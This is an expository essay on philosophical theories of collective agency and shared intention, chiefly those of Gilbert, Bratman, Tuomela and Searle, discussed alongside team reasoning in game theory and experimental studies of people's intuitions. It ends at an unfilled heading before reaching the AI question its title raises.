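# Collective agency and team reasoning: theories of acting together, and whether they apply to a single agent or an AI system

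## What makes acting together different from acting side by side?

Collective agency is the capacity of two or more agents to do something together, rather than each doing something similar alone. Philosophers call what they do together a joint action, and look for a collective intention behind it, which the participants would express by saying "we intend to do this." This is also called a "shared intention" or "we-intention." Two friends who take a walk together perform a joint action, but two strangers who happen to walk down the same street at the same pace do not, even if their movements look the same.

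Philosophers and social theorists have long asked what the friends have that the strangers lack. *Collective Intentionality* (2013), David Schweikard and Hans Bernhard Schmid's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the question from Aristotle and Rousseau to the founders of sociology. Émile Durkheim explained social facts by a collective consciousness, while Max Weber explained them by the attitudes of individuals. The present debate starts with Wilfrid Sellars, who wrote about "we-intentions" in the 1960s, and the label "collective intentionality" comes from a 1990 paper by John Searle.

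The philosopher Margaret Gilbert (1990), in *Walking Together*, looked for the difference by starting with one walker and adding conditions. Sue Jones is out alone on Horsebarn Road when a man in a black cloak begins to walk about a foot away from her. His nearness does not make this a joint walk, and it may alarm her. Gilbert then supposes that Sue recognises him as Jack Smith, whom she would like to know better, and that he would like her company too. Each now has the goal that they keep walking side by side. But Jack may read Sue's worried look as a wish to be alone, and Sue, who has heard that Jack is a recluse, may guess that he hopes she will turn back. So Gilbert adds common knowledge, which means roughly that the goals are completely out in the open between them. Both know that both have the goal, both know that both know this, and so on.

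She thinks matching goals and common knowledge are still not enough. If Jack drew ahead without noticing on a real walk together, Sue could call after him with some impatience, and both would understand that she was entitled to. With only matching goals and common knowledge, she can predict that he will slow down, since he wants her company, and she can think him foolish if he doesn't, but she has no standing to complain. Telling each other their goals explicitly doesn't change this. Whether this entitlement is part of the nature of joint action or merely tends to accompany it is one of the main disputes in the field.

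In Searle's best-known example, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, people scattered about a park each run to a shelter in the middle when it starts to rain. In a second scene, the same people make the same movements as dancers, in a piece composed for that park. Only the dancers are acting together. Everyone in both scenes has an intention of the form "I am running to the shelter", but a dancer has it because of a further intention, something like "we are performing the part of the piece where we run to the shelter". Since the movements are the same, Searle concluded that the difference is internal, a matter of what people intend. Philosophers in the tradition of Elizabeth Anscombe, who explain intention through intentional action and not as a state of mind behind it, may resist that conclusion. A further difficulty is that people can wreck an environment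 as an unintended side effect of many separate projects, and it is an open question whether they do so jointly.

### Where to put the "we"

If intention makes the difference, somebody must have the intention, and it is hard to say who. Suppose A and B each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow, and this is common knowledge between them. They may still be two tourists with the same itinerary. Schweikard and Schmid state the difficulty as a clash between two claims that most people in the debate accept in some version. The Irreducibility Claim is that collective intentionality is not just a sum or pattern of individual intentionality ("intentionality" covers every way a mind can be directed at something, such as intending, believing or fearing). The Individual Ownership Claim is that the participating individuals have the collective intentionality, and that all the intentionality an individual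 has is his or her own. This second claim is plausible because people's brains do not merge when they plan a trip, and because it seems that only A's own intentions can commit A to a course of action.

One could give up the ownership claim and say that the group has a mind, which does the intending. Searle refused to consider this, perhaps dogmatically, but there is an argument for leaving group minds out of an explanation of joint action even if they exist. For example, the United States might spend more on physics to win the space race. A graduate student funded by that money might do research on rockets without caring who gets to the moon. The student is part of the larger entity but isn't committed to its aim. Someone who takes part in a joint walk is committed to the walk, at least in the thin sense in which anyone who intends something is committed to it. So an explanation of the walk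 has to include something in the walkers' own minds.

An intention has a content (what someone intends), a mode (intending it, as opposed to believing or fearing it) and a subject (whoever has it). Schweikard and Schmid sort the theories by where they place the "we" among these three. Michael Bratman puts it in the content, so that A and B each intend that A and B visit the Taj Mahal together. Raimo Tuomela puts it in the mode, so that A and B each intend the visit in the "we-mode", as group members rather than as private persons. Gilbert puts it in the subject. The pair has the intention because A and B have together made a joint commitment, which neither can cancel alone. The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach focus instead on the reasoning that leads to the intention. In team reasoning, each person works out which combination of actions is best for the team and then does their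 part in it.

Searle is also a mode theorist, though an unusual one. He held that "we intend" is a primitive form of thought, which one person can have regardless of what anyone else is thinking. A man who believes he is helping push a stalled car can have the intention "we are pushing the car" even if the other man is only stretching his calves, or is a hallucination. This view fully respects individual ownership but leaves out any relation between the people involved. According to *Beyond the Big Four and the Big Five*, a survey of these theories, Searle had changed his mind by 2010 and required each participant to have beliefs about what the others intend.

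### Bratman's planning theory

Bratman's is the theory to beat, since it uses the least. If ordinary personal intentions, suitably connected, are enough for joint action, nobody needs plural subjects or special modes. His starting point is that human beings are planners. A man who plans to visit his sister in Boston next month buys a ticket, drops the idea of going to Paris, and leaves for later the question of how to get from the airport to her house. Rationality requires him to find means to what he intends, to keep his plans consistent, and not to reopen them without new information. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, argues that this capacity, given the right objects and the right setting, also suffices for acting together. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if:

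1. each intends that they travel together to Boston, where "travel together" could mean no more than sitting on the same plane;
2. each intends that this come about partly through the other's intention, which rules out delivering one's companion in the trunk of a car;
3. each intends that it come about through sub-plans that mesh, and through each responding to what the other does;
4. each one's intention will persist, other things being equal, if and only if the other's does;
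5. all of this is, to a large extent, out in the open between them.

Sharing an intention requires meshing sub-plans. Suppose two people both intend that they paint their house, but one means to paint it green all over and the other purple all over. They don't yet share an intention to paint it.

Cooperation follows from these elements and ordinary rationality. If one traveller needs help with the luggage, the other has a reason to give it, because helping is a means to the joint trip they both intend. Each also has a reason not to get in the other's way, since that would be inconsistent with the same intention. They can have different reasons for going, and in Bratman's view they need not owe each other anything. He imagines a string quartet of Ayn Rand readers who insist that they have no obligations to one another but still play together. He accepts that people who act together often have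 such obligations, but argues against Gilbert that each obligation needs its own moral argument.

Bratman claims that his five conditions are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. A counterexample would therefore have to be a pair of people who meet all five conditions and still only act side by side. *Collective Intentionality*, Schweikard and Schmid's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses the psychologist Michael Tomasello's view that children can share intentions before they fully grasp other minds. If Tomasello is right, common knowledge cannot be a condition of every joint action, but that is consistent with Bratman's claim.

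Critics have mostly objected to the first condition. David Velleman argued that to intend something is to settle it, and if one person can settle that two people will dine together, the dinner is hardly a shared decision. Bratman answers that people can intend something they don't wholly control, provided they can predict the rest. For example, someone can intend to work on a tan this afternoon if the forecast is good. In the joint case, the prediction rests on the fourth condition, because each person can be confident that if they keep intending the trip, the other will too. Predicting that a friend will turn up doesn't make it any less voluntary for the friend, though it may seem odd to treat a partner like the weather.

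Bratman's account also faces a charge of circularity, because it seems that nobody can intend that "we" do something unless there is already a "we" to refer to. Reading "travel together" in a thin sense, which even two strangers on the same plane satisfy, answers part of the charge. But Bratman then relies on mutual responsiveness to turn the thin activity into a joint one, and critics suspect that this reintroduces the collective element. Schweikard and Schmid think it is unclear whether he can answer them.

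In her reply, *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, Gilbert questions whether shared intention is stable on Bratman's account. A person can cancel a personal intention at will, so either the intentions Bratman starts from are not ordinary ones, or the shared intention can collapse whenever one party changes their mind. The fourth condition gives each traveller a reason to trust the other, but it also means that if one drops their intention, the other is set to do the same.

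Velleman's own proposal was that each person intends to act if the other intends to as well. But two people who will each go if the other goes have not yet decided to go, because staying at home fits their intentions just as well.

### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can define this gap precisely. Karpus and Gold (2016) show it with two small games in *Team Reasoning*. In both, two players each choose one of two options without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who chooses the column. A higher number means that the player prefers that outcome more, for whatever reason. The first game is Hi-Lo.

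| | Hi | Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Hi | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Lo | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Most people see at once that both players should choose Hi, but this does not follow from standard game theory. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Both choosing Hi is an equilibrium, since a player who switched to Lo would drop from 2 to 0. But both choosing Lo is also an equilibrium, since a player who switched to Hi would drop from 1 to 0.

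Suppose a player tries to reason her way to Hi. Hi is her best reply if she expects the other player to choose Hi. He will choose Hi if he expects her to, so she has to ask what he expects, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him. Common knowledge that both are rational only lengthens this chain, and she can conclude only that she should choose Hi if he will. If she thinks he will choose Hi with probability *p*, then Hi is worth 2*p* to her and Lo is worth 1 − *p*, so Hi is better only when *p* is above 1/3. She cannot infer from the theory that *p* is that high.

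If she thinks the other player will choose Hi with probability exactly 1/3, she is indifferent between Hi and Lo. This yields one more equilibrium, in which both players randomise and choose Hi one time in three. It gives each of them 2/3 on average, less than they would get by settling on Lo. Making Hi more attractive doesn't help, because if matching on Hi paid 10 instead of 2, players in this equilibrium would choose it only one time in eleven. Unselfishness doesn't help either, because the players' interests already coincide. Karpus and Gold point out that replacing each player's payoffs with the pair's ranking of the outcomes leaves the game unchanged.

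Weber noticed this difficulty long before. He observed that the situation becomes unstable when everyone openly knows that each person's choice depends on what he expects of the others. He also observed that people get round this by acting as if they had an agreement and relying on one another to do what they ought, though he did not count this as fully rational. Bacharach (2006), in *The Hi-Lo Paradox*, found it ironic that a theory so central to the study of coordination has no straightforward explanation for some of the simplest forms of coordination.

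The other game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which C stands for cooperating and D for defecting.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This time best-reply reasoning gives a definite answer. Defecting yields 3 rather than 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. So each should defect whatever the other does, and both defecting is the only Nash equilibrium. They get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. At least outside the profession of game theory, people disagree about whether a rational player could cooperate here. Hi-Lo is therefore the clearer case against the standard theory, because hardly anyone thinks that Lo is just as reasonable as Hi.

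The games are also relevant to accounts of collective intention. In 1988 Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller analysed a we-intention, roughly, as an intention to do one's part, together with the beliefs that the joint action can succeed and that the group's members mutually believe this. Searle gave the counterexample of a business school class whose graduates all believe in Adam Smith's invisible hand. Each intends to help humanity by pursuing his own selfish interests, and expects the others to do the same. They seem to fit the analysis, but they are not cooperating.

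Gold and Sugden (2006), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, make the objection general. The core forms of the standard analyses, they argue, imply that all Nash equilibrium behaviour results from collective intentions. Two players who both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma each intend to defect and expect the other to defect, and all this can be common knowledge, yet they are clearly not acting together. There is a fair reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*, which is that Tuomela and Miller speak of people who intend to do their *parts*, and players in a Prisoner's Dilemma don't see themselves that way. But this reply depends on the word "part", and it is hard to say what a part is without mentioning the joint action it belongs to. Gold and Sugden instead locate the cooperative element in the reasoning that leads people to the intention. Their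 critics answer that people sometimes form a joint intention without any reasoning, and that reasoning as a team may already require some sense of doing something together.

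## What is a joint commitment, and what does it explain?

Gilbert finds the cooperative element in a bond between the participants, which she calls a joint commitment. Two people can create this bond in a moment by saying "Shall we?" and "Okay," without working out what would be best for them. Her explanation starts with how one person binds herself when she makes up her mind.

### Personal and joint commitments

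In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) describes Sophia, who decides to have lunch at Café Rosso and then absent-mindedly walks the other way. When Sophia notices, she criticises herself. Gilbert thinks she has grounds to, because it is a mistake, other things being equal, to act against a decision that one has not changed, even if one made it on a whim. So the decision gives Sophia "sufficient reason" to go to Café Rosso. Gilbert means that Sophia rationally ought to go, all else being equal, not that she has a moral duty to.

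This is a personal commitment. Sophia makes it alone, need not tell anyone, and can cancel it alone by changing her mind. Gilbert calls it a commitment "of the will" because it comes from Sophia's own decision. Other commitments can arise without such a decision. Someone who regularly brings food to a homeless person may be morally required to continue because that person now relies on her.

A joint commitment is also a commitment of the will, but two or more people make it together, and it binds them jointly. Suppose Bob says to Lily, "Shall we dance?" and she says, "Yes, let's." Each has openly expressed readiness to be committed with the other to dancing together, and this is common knowledge between them, so they are now jointly committed. Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, adds that the readiness must be genuine.

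On Gilbert's account, Bob and Lily each help to make one commitment, which does not exist until both have spoken. They are not exchanging conditional intentions of the kind Velleman proposed, in which Bob would decide to dance if Lily does, and Lily's answer would then meet his condition.

People can also form a joint commitment without making an agreement. If Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and they exchange pleased glances and start planning the trip, they share an intention to go. People can also authorise one person to commit them all. If Jane tells her husband Tom to decide where they go, and he says "Okay", his choice will bind them both. But a moral need for cooperation does not create a joint commitment by itself. If two people could save someone from drowning only by making a plan together, they may have a moral duty to make one, but they are not jointly committed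 until they express their readiness.

### Acting "as a body"

A joint commitment is always a commitment to do something "as a body", where "doing" includes intending, believing and accepting a rule. Gilbert means that the people involved are to imitate a single person who does that thing, as far as they can through what each of them says and does. For example, if Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believe that Joe is a brilliant mathematician, Betty must not look amazed when he tells her he is about to prove an important theorem, though she is free to think privately that he has no chance.

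On Gilbert's definition, two people share an intention to do something if and only if they are jointly committed to intend as a body to do it. If they intend to give the spare room one coat of paint, neither should repaint a wall the other has just finished. The commitment leaves open who paints which wall, but it gives them a framework for deciding. When one proposes a reasonable plan, the other already has some obligation not to reject it capriciously.

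Each party to a joint commitment therefore has an individual commitment to do their part in fulfilling it. This individual commitment differs from a personal commitment because neither party can create or cancel it alone. The parties will normally form personal intentions to help them carry it out. For example, a painter who has agreed to fetch the paint may intend to start the car. But Gilbert, unlike Bratman, does not take the shared intention to be made up of personal intentions.

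Gilbert uses "plural subject" to mean only people who are jointly committed in some way. She denies that a new centre of consciousness appears when people make a joint commitment, though the phrase suggests a group mind. In ProtoSociology's *The Joint Commitment Account* (2018), a volume of essays on her work, Donald Baxter quotes her denial that she is introducing a new kind of entity. She does give up the assumption that only a single human being can have an intention. An intention of ours must rest on something different from an intention of mine, but she sees no reason to think it impossible.

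Thomas Smith, in the same volume, thinks Gilbert could assume even less. He accepts that people can jointly commit themselves, that each then has obligations to the others, and that none can get out alone. But he argues that none of this requires a further state of commitment that they share. If he is right, the act of committing and its consequences for each person are enough to explain most of what she wants to explain.

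### A walk to the bank

In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) lists four facts that any theory of joint action should explain, and illustrates most of them with one example. Marta and José have agreed to walk to the bank together, and on the way José suddenly stops.

Marta is in a position to ask José what he is doing, demand that he keep walking, and rebuke him. A bystander is not obviously in that position. For Gilbert, saying that Marta has the standing to demand this is another way of saying that José owes it to her to keep walking, and that she has a right against him that he do so. Gilbert calls such obligations directed because José has them to Marta in particular. Marta can have the standing to make a demand without being justified in making it. If José looks ill, for example, she should probably ask what is wrong instead. A robber with a gun can order people to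 hand over their money, but he has no standing to demand it in Gilbert's sense.

Gilbert explains Marta's standing with an idea from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, that to demand something is to demand it as one's own. Marta and José together determined how each of them ought to act. In Gilbert's phrase, they have "put their dibs" on each other's future actions, so Marta is asking for something that already belongs, in a sense, to the two of them. This is the least secure step in the theory. Gilbert acknowledges that being under a constraint is different from owing someone something. The step from José's constraint to his debt to Marta rests on the intuition that helping to impose a constraint gives one a claim on whoever is under it, and Gilbert offers little else to persuade someone who doesn't share that intuition.

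Suppose José says, "I'm going back home," and turns around. Marta may well feel that he should have asked her first. If he had said, "Do you mind if I go home?" and she had agreed, he could have left without fault. Gilbert calls this requirement to get the other person's agreement concurrence. She explains that José and Marta made the commitment together, so neither can cancel it alone. If José walks home anyway, he breaks the commitment rather than cancelling it.

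The requirement to get the other party's agreement depends on what the parties understand themselves to be doing. If Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue, and they both understand that they will walk and talk only as long as it suits them both, Fred has no complaint when she says, "I'm stopping here." But she may need his agreement if she instead announces that she will come with him all the way to Central Park. People who say that they *can't* go on also tend to escape the requirement, whether or not they are telling the truth. And José might sometimes be morally permitted, or even obliged, to go home even if Marta doesn't agree.

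Suppose instead that José says nothing and keeps walking, but neither of them wants to reach the bank any more. Marta plans to start a nasty quarrel halfway, and José plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert thinks they may still be walking to the bank together, and that getting there is still their collective goal. She calls this disjunction. The commitment can continue without their personal goals because it never consisted of them.

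This is the most disputed of the four facts. In the 2009 paper, Gilbert tells a similar story about two hikers, Ned and Olive, who plan to climb to the top of a hill. Each secretly decides to go only halfway. When they meet a friend, Olive tells her that their intention is to hike to the top, and Gilbert takes this to be true. Bratman replied that once Ned has changed his mind, they no longer have a shared intention. Gilbert also argues from Bratman's own view that people can make a binding agreement without intending to keep it. As soon as two people agree to go to the library, she says, it is correct to say that they intend to go, so a shared intention cannot require that each of them personally intends it. Bratman could answer that we say this only because we assume that people who make agreements are sincere.

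The bank example is also in some tension with Gilbert's own definition of acting together, which requires each party to act in light of the joint commitment and in order to promote its fulfilment. Marta and José meet this condition only if they are still walking along the street because of the commitment. Once Marta starts the quarrel, she is no longer acting to promote their goal, though she is still committed to it.

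The remaining fact, which Gilbert calls motivational sufficiency, is that a collective goal can explain what a person does even if that person has no matching personal goal. "We are storming the Bastille" is enough to explain why I am rushing forward. Marta's next step towards the bank makes sense because *they* are going there. Gilbert gives several reasons why a party to a joint commitment would conform to it. Each party is under a constraint that mere inclination does not outweigh, cannot remove that constraint alone, and owes conformity to someone who may otherwise complain. A party may also have personal motives, such as avoiding a rebuke or not wanting to let the other down.

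### Is the account circular?

People become jointly committed by expressing their readiness to be jointly committed, so the explanation seems to use the idea it is meant to explain. Similarly, two people at a wedding become married by declaring that they are willing to be married. This is harmless as long as we can also say what marriage is. Gilbert can do the same for joint commitment by saying who makes it, whom it binds and who can cancel it. Her account still implies that people need some grasp of joint commitment before they can make their first one, and small children may lack it. Felipe León and Dan Zahavi, in the ProtoSociology volume, argue that research in developmental psychology counts against Gilbert's view that collective emotions require joint commitments.

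Neil Williams argues that Gilbert's 1989 book *On Social Facts* is circular in a different way. He objects to theories that start with fully functioning individuals outside all social relations and then combine them into groups. If such a theory is meant to describe how *all* groups form, he argues, it has to presuppose some earlier collectivity. For example, Bob and Lily can say "Shall we dance?" to each other because they share a language, but Gilbert holds that a group's language itself rests on joint commitment.

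Williams attacks a stronger claim than the one Gilbert makes in the 2009 paper. She analyses cases in which particular people without authority over each other share an intention, and leaves open whether these cases came first historically. If Williams is right, Gilbert's theory can't explain the origin of society, at least until someone shows how people could make the first joint commitments without conventional signals. It could still be a correct account of what Marta and José have.

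### Are the obligations just moral ones?

José led Marta to expect his company and she relied on it, so ordinary morality may be enough to explain what he did wrong and why she can complain, without a special kind of obligation. Thomas Scanlon uses a moral principle of fidelity to explain why breaking a promise is wrong, and Bratman thinks something similar often applies to people who act together.

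Gilbert agrees that it often does, but thinks that it leaves something out, because expectations and reliance are effects of a shared intention, while people treat the intention itself as the ground for complaint. In another of her examples, Queenie and Rom are walking to the shops when Queenie stops and says she is going no further. Rom only has to say "We're on our way to the shops!" to explain why she can't just decide that. Gilbert also argues that a principle like Scanlon's would show only that Queenie is morally required to go on, not that Rom has the standing to demand it as something he is owed.

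Jeffrey Helmreich disputes that last point. In his ProtoSociology essay, he argues that moral requirements can also, in the right circumstances, create obligations that one person owes to another and that hold whatever their content. This removes one of Gilbert's reasons for looking outside morality. Yet Helmreich concludes that joint commitment may explain the duty to keep promises more plausibly than such a moral requirement does.

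Bratman and Gilbert disagree about what people owe each other when a plan is immoral or one party was forced into it. Bratman thinks that someone who coerces another person into a shared activity is not entitled to that person's participation. In Gilbert's version, someone agrees to play tennis only because the other player threatens to blow up his house. She thinks the victim does owe the threatener the game. The victim may be justified in not turning up, and the threatener may not be justified in rebuking him, but the threatener still has the standing to do so. Similarly, she thinks that if two people share an intention to do something evil, each owes the other his part, though neither ought to do it all things considered. Many readers will find such standing rather empty, but it would explain why a criminal who backs out can feel that he has betrayed his accomplices, even if he was right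 to back out.

Gilbert's reply to another of Bratman's cases is weaker. Bratman imagines two duet singers who make it clear that neither is promising anything and that each may change her mind. Gilbert answers that they do have obligations, along with a side agreement to proceed as if they had none. This is possible, but if Gilbert can say it whenever people who act together recognise no obligations, it is hard to see what could count as a counterexample to her view.

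Marta's standing may instead come from social rules about walks and appointments. Gilbert would not regard this as a rival explanation, because she analyses social conventions and rules as joint commitments too, so Marta would be relying on a joint commitment of a larger group. This won't persuade anyone who thinks a convention is only a pattern of behaviour that people expect. In the same ProtoSociology volume, Antonella Carassa and Marco Colombetti look for the source of rights and obligations in psychology. They argue that people have a specialised capacity for dealing with them, including a set of emotions, which evolved to support cooperation. Such an account might explain why a rebuke feels appropriate, but it leaves open whether José owes Marta anything.

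### Does "we" refer to a plural subject?

Gilbert also holds that the word "we", in one central use, refers to a plural subject or helps to bring one into being. Part of her evidence is that "we" can sound too intimate. A woman might mind if a man she hardly knows asks, "Shall we go for a walk?" but not if he asks, "Would you like to go for a walk with me?"

Jansen (2018), in *We are no Plural Subject*, argues that "we" just refers to several people, one of whom is the speaker. He accepts that "We drank a bottle of beer" can mean one bottle between us or one each, but he traces the ambiguity to the predicate rather than to "we". "The students wrote a short story" is ambiguous in the same way, and nobody concludes that "the students" has two meanings. People can also say, "We planned to go on strike and were then fired for it." They planned the strike together but each lost their own job,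 and using one "we" for both doesn't sound like a pun.

He then gives collective statements that involve no joint commitment. "We humans are too many" can't be true of each human separately, yet humanity has never jointly committed itself to anything. "We have nothing in common" expresses no intimacy. Gilbert had argued that asking "Shall we play chess?" of an acquaintance who has falsely claimed to play would be odd, partly because of the "we". Jansen points out that "Would you play chess with me?" would be just as odd.

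These are good arguments about the pronoun, but they count less against the theory of joint action. Gilbert says that one can accept her definition of "plural subject" without her conjecture that everyday sentences refer to plural subjects. Jansen himself allows that some of the groups we call "we" have joint commitments. Gilbert does lose a piece of evidence, because she cannot infer from the way people use "we" that they think of themselves as jointly committed.

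### What moves someone who could gain by defecting?

In Hi-Lo, a joint commitment to choose Hi would give each player sufficient reason to choose it. But the players have to be able to express their readiness to commit, and they may not be able to if they choose separately without communicating. Gilbert argued in 1990 that rationality alone is not enough for the players to coordinate, but that jointly accepting a principle would be enough. Paul Weirich replies in the ProtoSociology volume that fully rational players may coordinate without this joint acceptance.

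The Prisoner's Dilemma is harder, because a player can gain by breaking the commitment. *On Acting Because of a Joint Commitment* (Tossut 2015) uses the same payoffs as the earlier table, except that a player who cooperates alone gets −3 instead of 0. Tossut interprets Gilbert using Bacharach's theory, in which people who identify with a group consider the group's payoffs instead of their own. Adding the two players' payoffs gives the group 4 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, and 0 if only one cooperates.

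Suppose the players are jointly committed to cooperate, and one of them considers asking the other for permission to defect, as Gilbert's concurrence requirement suggests she should. If she considers only the pair's payoffs, she has no reason to ask, because cooperation is best for the pair. If she considers only her own, she should defect without asking, because a request would warn her partner. Her partner should refuse permission whether he considers the pair's payoffs or only his own, though in the second case he should then defect himself and hope that she cooperates. Tossut concludes that it is never rational to ask for permission or to give it, although getting permission is supposed to be the proper way out of a joint commitment.

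Gilbert's 2013 book *Joint Commitment* suggests a different picture. Tossut quotes Gilbert as saying there that a joint commitment gives people sufficient reasons that they cannot remove at will, but leaves them able to follow their own best judgment. They still have inclinations that can pull them away from what reason requires. Breaking away from the commitment may sometimes be rationally required, sometimes only permitted, and sometimes neither. Tossut thinks this does not fit the rest of Gilbert's theory. Either the commitment merely changes each person's own payoffs, in which case individual rationality alone explains what they do, or the group's payoff has to depend on how each member fares, in which case the group's point of view is no longer independent of its members'.

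But Gilbert does not have to accept that a rational person always maximises a payoff, whether her own or the group's. She starts from the example of Sophia, who makes a mistake if she forgets her decision and walks past Café Rosso, even if another café would have been just as good. If decisions bind in this way, Gilbert can say that the player has sufficient reason to cooperate because she is committed to it, and that the commitment excludes considerations such as gaining one more unit for herself. A critic who thinks that only payoffs matter will reject the example of Sophia too, so the disagreement is already about individual decisions. Tossut's result about permission is also less damaging than it looks. In a game where nothing changes after the players commit themselves, they may well have no good reason to release each other. People usually ask to be released because something has changed,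 such as the state of José's knee.

Gilbert doesn't fully explain how much a joint commitment can outweigh. The threat of a rebuke doesn't help answer this, because if the payoffs include everything the players care about, they already include the unpleasantness of being rebuked. Any further reason to conform must come from the commitment itself, which binds "all else being equal". Gilbert says that inclinations and desires don't outweigh it, but she gives no general measure of what does.

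### What do other people think?

Gilbert relies heavily on her own sense of what we would say about cases like these. She also claims that people who share an intention understand that they have these obligations and that the obligations are part of what a shared intention is. So it matters whether non-philosophers agree with her.

*Intuitions about Joint Commitment* (Michael and Butterfill, 2022) reports three preregistered online experiments using Gilbert's stories. In the first, 92 people each read one of three versions of the hill walk. In one version, Ned and Olive have a plan to reach the top and nothing goes wrong. In another, both have secretly decided to stop halfway. In the third, they have no joint plan, and Olive comes across Ned on the path after she has decided to go only halfway. Each version ends with Olive telling Pam, "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill." Participants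 rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that her statement was accurate, that the two had a commitment to walk to the top, and that they had an obligation to do so.

The second experiment, with 91 people, changed Olive's words to "We will walk to the top of the hill." The third, with 63 people, used a five-set tennis match, since hikers can finish a walk alone but tennis players can't finish a match alone. It had no version without a joint plan. The average ratings were:

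| | Plan intact | Both have secretly given up | No joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill, "our intention": statement accurate | 4.56 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| Hill, "our intention": commitment | 4.08 | 2.43 | 2.89 |
| Hill, "we will": statement accurate | 4.50 | 2.44 | 2.71 |
| Hill, "we will": commitment | 4.19 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| Tennis: statement accurate | 3.88 | 3.47 | – |
| Tennis: commitment | 3.70 | 2.83 | – |

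If Gilbert is right, the ratings for walkers who have secretly given up should match those for the intact plan and be higher than those for people without a joint plan. In the hill story, they were far below the ratings for the intact plan and no higher than those for people without a joint plan. In the tennis story, ratings of the statement did not differ significantly between the two versions, as Gilbert would expect, but ratings of commitment did. Answers about obligation did not differ between the versions in any experiment, and in the tennis story they averaged about 2.7 and 2.8, on the disagreement side of the scale. Participants who saw more of a commitment in the hill story also tended to rate Olive's statement as more accurate, which fits Gilbert's view, but the tennis experiment did not show this link.

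This is evidence against disjunction, but not strong evidence against the whole theory. When Olive has secretly given up, her statement to Pam is misleading, and some participants may have rated it lower for that reason. "Obligation" may also sound too strong for a casual walk, especially to people who don't have Gilbert's non-moral sense in mind. Michael and Butterfill point out that in their stories both parties give up, so Gilbert could still be right that one party alone cannot cancel the intention. They also allow that people may link commitment and joint action implicitly, in ways that direct questions don't reveal. Gilbert could welcome this, since she describes her account as the deep structure of our thought about acting together, for which everyday language may have no word. But then her theory needs evidence other than what people say when asked.

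Javier Gomez-Lavin and Matthew Rachar tested the concurrence requirement more directly. According to Michael and Butterfill, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar's 2019 study found evidence against intuitions said to support Bratman, but did not directly support Gilbert. In a follow-up study, participants seemed to think that someone who leaves a joint action should notify the partner but does not have to ask permission. On that view, José's "I'm going back home" would be acceptable. But Guido Löhr noted that the researchers had asked whether people "should" notify and whether they "have to" ask permission. People may think they should vote in a local election without thinking they have to, so the wording could explain at least part of the difference. Michael and Butterfill add that signs of obligation were as strong in minimal interactions as in clear cases of joint action, which neither Gilbert's account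 nor Bratman's would lead us to expect.

### What the theory requires of a party

A party to a joint commitment does not have to want the goal personally, believe that it is morally acceptable, or share a mind with the others. In the basic case, where nobody has authority to commit the rest, each party does have to:

- have at least one other party to make the commitment with, who could refuse to join and could later refuse to release them;
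- be able to make decisions, and to treat a decision as binding until they change their mind;
- understand joint commitment well enough to know that they can't cancel one alone;
- be genuinely ready to enter the commitment and express this openly, so that everyone's readiness becomes common knowledge;
- fit their words and actions to those of the others, so that together they act as a single agent with that intention would;
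- be able to act on the commitment when their own inclinations point elsewhere;
- owe the others their part, and have the standing to demand the others' parts and to rebuke anyone who defaults;
- obtain the others' concurrence before leaving, unless they all understood from the start that anyone could simply go.

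## What is it to act in the we-mode?

The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela explains joint action by how each participant thinks, whereas Gilbert explains it by a bond that people create between themselves. In Tuomela's terms, people act in the we-mode when they think and act as members of a group, and in the I-mode when they think and act as private persons. He developed this distinction over several decades and set it out most fully in his 2013 book *Social Ontology*.

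### One house, painted in three ways

Suppose Anna shares a house with Ben and Carla, and spends a Saturday painting the window frames. She might do this in the I-mode, because the flaking paint outside her own bedroom annoys her. What Ben and Carla do that day doesn't matter to her unless they get in the way.

She might instead do it in the pro-group I-mode. She wants the household to have its house freshly painted, guesses what Ben and Carla will do, and decides that painting the frames is the most useful thing she can contribute. She acts for the household's benefit, but the goal and the decision are still her own.

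In the we-mode, the three of them have accepted painting the house as the household's goal, and Anna paints the frames because that is her part. She may privately think the old paint was fine.

In *Response to Kirk Ludwig's paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning*, Tuomela accepts that a person can act in either the I-mode or the we-mode, but denies that a single action can be in both at once, because success means something different in each. The important comparison is with the pro-group I-mode, in which someone acts as a private person but cares about the good of a group, such as their household. If acting in the we-mode only meant being unselfish, that person would already be doing it.

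### The three criteria

Tuomela's first criterion is that members act for a group reason. One such reason for Anna is that the household's goal is to paint the house. From this and her beliefs about how to get a house painted, she can work out her part. Tuomela distinguishes this group reason from the household's own reason for painting, which might be that the walls are getting damp. Anna can act for a group reason even if she has no private reason to paint.

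Under the collectivity condition, members are necessarily "in the same boat". If the household's goal is that "we have painted our house", it is achieved for all three members or for none. But if three neighbours each want their own front door painted, one can succeed while the others fail. The pro-group I-mode is harder to distinguish from the we-mode here, because if Anna, Ben and Carla each privately want the house painted, they will also all succeed or all fail. Tuomela answers that they then have three separate goals that happen to coincide, whereas in the we-mode there is only one goal.

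The remaining criterion is collective commitment. The members have bound themselves as a group to painting the house. Anna can't be collectively committed if the others aren't, and she normally needs the group's permission to drop out. This resembles Gilbert's joint commitment, but Tuomela doesn't think it always creates obligations that members owe each other. Sometimes it creates only a practical "ought", such as that they ought to buy paint because they can't carry out their intention without it.

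### What kind of thing is the group?

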